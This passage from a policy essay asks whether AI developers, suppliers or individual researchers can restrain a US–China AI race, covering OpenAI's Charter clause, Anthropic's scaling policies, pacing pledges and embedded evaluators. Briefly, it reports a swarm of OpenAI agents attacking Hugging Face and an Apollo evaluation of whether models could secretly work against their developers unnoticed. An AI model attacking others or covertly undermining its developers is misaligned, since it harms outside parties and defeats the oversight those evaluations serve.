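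Russia was the only third state to join the two leaders in talks. Vladimir Putin spoke with Xi and Trump for about 90 minutes on the same day. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarises their joint declaration, which covered nuclear war, nuclear proliferation, reform of the United Nations, energy supplies and the International Criminal Court. The summary does not mention AI. Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times that "nothing of significance was agreed".

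None of these accounts gives a third state a role in the AI dialogue as a messenger, certifier or inspector. The American position makes such a role unlikely for now. Trump used his speech to the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Two governments can report incidents to each other over a direct line and, with good will, discuss human control without outside help. Outsiders could contribute more to testing models before release. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about how to measure a dangerous ability, experts from Singapore, South Korea or Britain could develop a common test and publish the method, as the Swedish and Norwegian seismologists did for nuclear explosions. Each power could run the test on its own systems, so neither would have to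 trust the experts' loyalties. Checking that the other power had reported its results honestly would still require inspections, and neither government has said that it would let a third state carry them out.

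## Whether an AI developer can hold the balance

The American and Chinese governments can discuss how to test AI, but companies build it and decide when to release it. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right", partly because they know more about their models than governments do. A company might therefore be able to stabilize a race that a middle power could not.

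An AI developer or supplier could try to hold the balance in three ways. A developer could give up its own project and help a rival. It could promise to hold back if other developers do. Or a company that sells chips or cloud capacity to several developers could threaten to stop supplying any that became reckless. The first and third strategies shift support between rivals, as a pivot does. A developer that promises conditional restraint is still competing in the race, and it influences the others only by offering to do as they do.

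### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

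This would be conditional bandwagoning, because OpenAI would join the leader only if the leader was careful. The reward for being careful could be large. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can spend six more months on safety, with help from OpenAI's researchers, and still be three months ahead. A reckless leader would get no help and would still have OpenAI three months behind.

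However, OpenAI did not name an outside judge, so it would have to decide for itself that a competitor shared its values, took enough care and was likely to succeed soon. Each of those findings would hurt its own business. If OpenAI put the rival's chance of success at 45 per cent and independent forecasters put it at 55, OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its commitment. It could also do so by claiming to be just as close to AGI itself.

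The two-year window no longer seems remote. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher might not qualify as AGI under the Charter, which defines AGI more broadly as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But if OpenAI believes its schedule, it has reason to ask whether a competitor has already met the trigger condition.

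It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but the new principles it published that April do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Euronews also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and arguing for sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. That is a serious objection to the clause, because two leading developers working together would concentrate power further.

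Investors would also object. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts OpenAI's value after its restructuring at more than $500 billion and predicts that a stock market listing will increase the pressure to make money. Shareholders who invested because they expected OpenAI to win would probably sue to stop it from helping a rival win, so a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

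### Restraint that depends on rivals

Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

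It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
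- **Careful rivals.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when the temptation to cut safety is greatest. The condition about careful rivals is also hard to meet, because a single rival that falls short releases Anthropic from its promise. If each of four competitors had an independent 70 per cent chance of proving its case, all four would do so only 24 per cent of the time. The real figure might be higher, since developers copy one another.

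Anthropic also makes this judgment itself. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the risk reports. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must also approve. The board can change the whole policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contained the appendix on competitors in July.

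The change cost Anthropic some trust. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

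An earlier dispute of this kind concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later said its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now think developers' safety commitments are worthless.

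Anthropic's reasoning is still strategically sound. A lone developer that stopped for a year would probably lose its influence over the others, and promising to be as careful as they are gives them some reason to be careful. But two developers with this same policy would both keep racing until someone gave each of them strong evidence about the other.

### The pacing pledges of 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to supply it. He wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that July. He set out three steps:

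1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in, regardless of what other companies did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

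Anthropic has largely done what it promised. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

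OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also found a footnote in which OpenAI said that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

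In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention the pledge. Apollo's terms do place some limits on OpenAI, which cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

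### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay.

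Six weeks is a meaningful delay if American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, because a developer with a three-month lead would give up half of it. Competitors did not stop, however. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the announcement, counts four frontier models that Google had released since mid-October. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but the limits were meant for later and did not slow OpenAI's current work.

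Anthropic also began to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait has little effect at today's speed, since it lengthens the cycle by at most 12 per cent if a new generation takes four months to build. It would matter far more if AI learned to build its successor in days, because new models could then contribute to the next generation at most 26 times a year under the 14-day rule, and about four to six times under the rule Amodei wants.

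Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the newsletter accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In terms of Fearon's theory of commitment, the prospectus tied Anthropic's hands a little, but only on a decision it had already made.

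The table sorts the promises by whether they depend on other developers and whether anyone else can check them.

| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? | Who outside the company can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a careful leader | Yes | Nobody |
| Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead | Yes | Reviewers of its risk reports, in part |
| Anthropic will delay to match careful rivals | Yes | Reviewers, if the rivals also publish evidence |
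| Anthropic will admit evaluators | No | METR |
| OpenAI will admit evaluators | No, though it was following Anthropic | Its four assessors, within OpenAI's limits |
| Anthropic will start pretraining six weeks late | No | Probably METR |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model | No | Probably METR |
| Developers will limit their pace together | Yes | Nobody yet, because there is no agreement |

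Most of the unconditional promises require little sacrifice or last only a short time, and most promises that require a large sacrifice depend on what rivals do, as one would expect of companies in a race. The smaller promises can still be useful. If evaluators inside every laboratory published what they saw, Anthropic could tell whether its rivals had met its conditions, and they could check Anthropic in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports bringing in evaluators before attempting mutual pacing, since hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. However, Google and xAI would also have to let evaluators in.

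### Suppliers that serve several developers

Companies that sell chips or computing power look more like Crawford's pivots than the developers do. Several rival developers need these suppliers, which can in principle refuse to sell to any one of them. A cloud company could act faster than a chip designer and might notice a large training run before the public did, but it would not necessarily know whether the customer had skipped safety tests.

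Developers protect themselves by using many suppliers. OpenAI has committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and The Decoder lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank as its partners. If one withdrew, the others could replace some of what OpenAI lost. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has a team designing its own chips and has made deals for $500 billion of computing power.

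The money also makes a supplier's threat to withhold computing power hard to believe. OpenAI's commitments average $200 billion per partner, although the real shares differ. If a supplier borrows to build data centres for one customer and then leaves them idle, it may suffer before the customer does. Suppliers have shown little wish to sell less for the sake of caution. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that when Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked him.

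A supplier's threat to cut off a developer is weaker still if the supplier owns shares in it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google followed with $2 billion, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. Suppose a supplier owns a tenth of a developer worth $1 trillion, and cutting the developer off would reduce its value by a fifth. The supplier would lose $20 billion on its shares, on top of any lost sales. It could much more easily cut off a competitor in which it owned nothing, but then its motives would look commercial.

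Google has this problem in an extreme form. It builds Gemini, has invested in Anthropic and supplies OpenAI. If it stopped serving OpenAI on safety grounds, OpenAI could plausibly accuse it of sabotaging a competitor, and other developers would rush to find suppliers that did not build models. A supplier would be more credible if it wrote the same safety conditions into every contract and let an outside body decide when a customer had broken them. Even then, a developer might switch to a supplier with looser terms.

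### Competition law and the home government

Suppliers could solve that problem by all adopting the same terms, and developers could slow down with less fear if they agreed on a pace. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that the American government would have to grant an exemption before competitors could discuss limits.

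A developer that delays its own training is acting alone, so it has little to fear from these laws. OpenAI's Charter clause looks much legally riskier, because a contract for one leading developer to stop competing with another and lend it staff and computers is close to what antitrust officials exist to prevent. Such a contract would probably need their approval.

Critics also suspect that limits on pace would suit the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's account that large laboratories could afford the lawyers and would end up writing the rules. Amodei proposes putting the limits into law and applying them only to developers at or near the frontier. That would spare small companies, but it would not stop the largest ones from influencing what Congress wrote. Because legislation is slow, Amodei also thinks companies should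 set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A developer is also subject to its own government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. In Segal's judgement, the designation was apparently meant to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. Anthropic could refuse its government something, but it faced consequences for doing so. The export directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, showed that Washington could also control whom the company served.

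No American developer could therefore credibly threaten to take its models or researchers to China. Anthropic would not want to, since it refuses to sell to companies based there and supports export controls. A Chinese developer would have even less freedom, because the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and, as Segal puts it, is "in command". At most, a developer can hold the balance between other developers in its own country or in allied countries. Even there, a government that wanted to dash could favour a more cooperative company.

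### Researchers who can leave

A company that promised to support a rival would also need its employees to cooperate, and AI researchers have often left to join or start competitors. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* recounts that when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, team leader Jan Leike went to Anthropic and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence. If OpenAI decided to support Anthropic, some of OpenAI's best researchers might join Google or start another company instead, so the number of companies in the race might not fall.

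A developer that slows down faces a similar danger. The engineers Anthropic is moving from capabilities work to safety could leave to do their old work at a competitor. But a company that goes too fast may lose people who care about safety. In September, shortly before Amodei published his first essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

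Individual researchers may thus be the most mobile pivotal actors in the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using recruits this way. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. His account is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in it and gives no figures.

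### The charge of adding another racer

Amodei calls this effect the "Race to the Top", and it is his main reply to the most basic criticism of Anthropic, that a company worried about a race should not have joined one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others both to improve their safety practices and to race towards superintelligence themselves. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers the practices at the "top" far from adequate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives the same worry a formal basis.

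Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without a safety-minded entrant, and that its entry speeds up the race enough to raise the risk to 25 per cent. The entrant then has to cut the whole industry's risk by a fifth just to undo the harm. Cutting the risk from its own models by a fifth would not be enough, because other developers' models are dangerous too.

Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but he argues that the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. In October he told the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had supported California's safety law, delayed Mythos and clashed with the Pentagon. The Mythos delay lasted from February to June and, by his estimate, probably used up much of a lead of several months. Calvin's complaints included the vast computing deals, the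 weaker scaling policy and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also cited the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment fits poorly with Amodei's later statement that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

Some evidence suggests that other developers copy Anthropic. After it published its first scaling policy in 2023, leading competitors released their own versions, and Altman promised embedded evaluators as soon as Amodei proposed them. But OpenAI's version of that promise gave evaluators less access than Anthropic's. Other developers can also copy a retreat. When Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, Mowshowitz asked why any other developer should make one.
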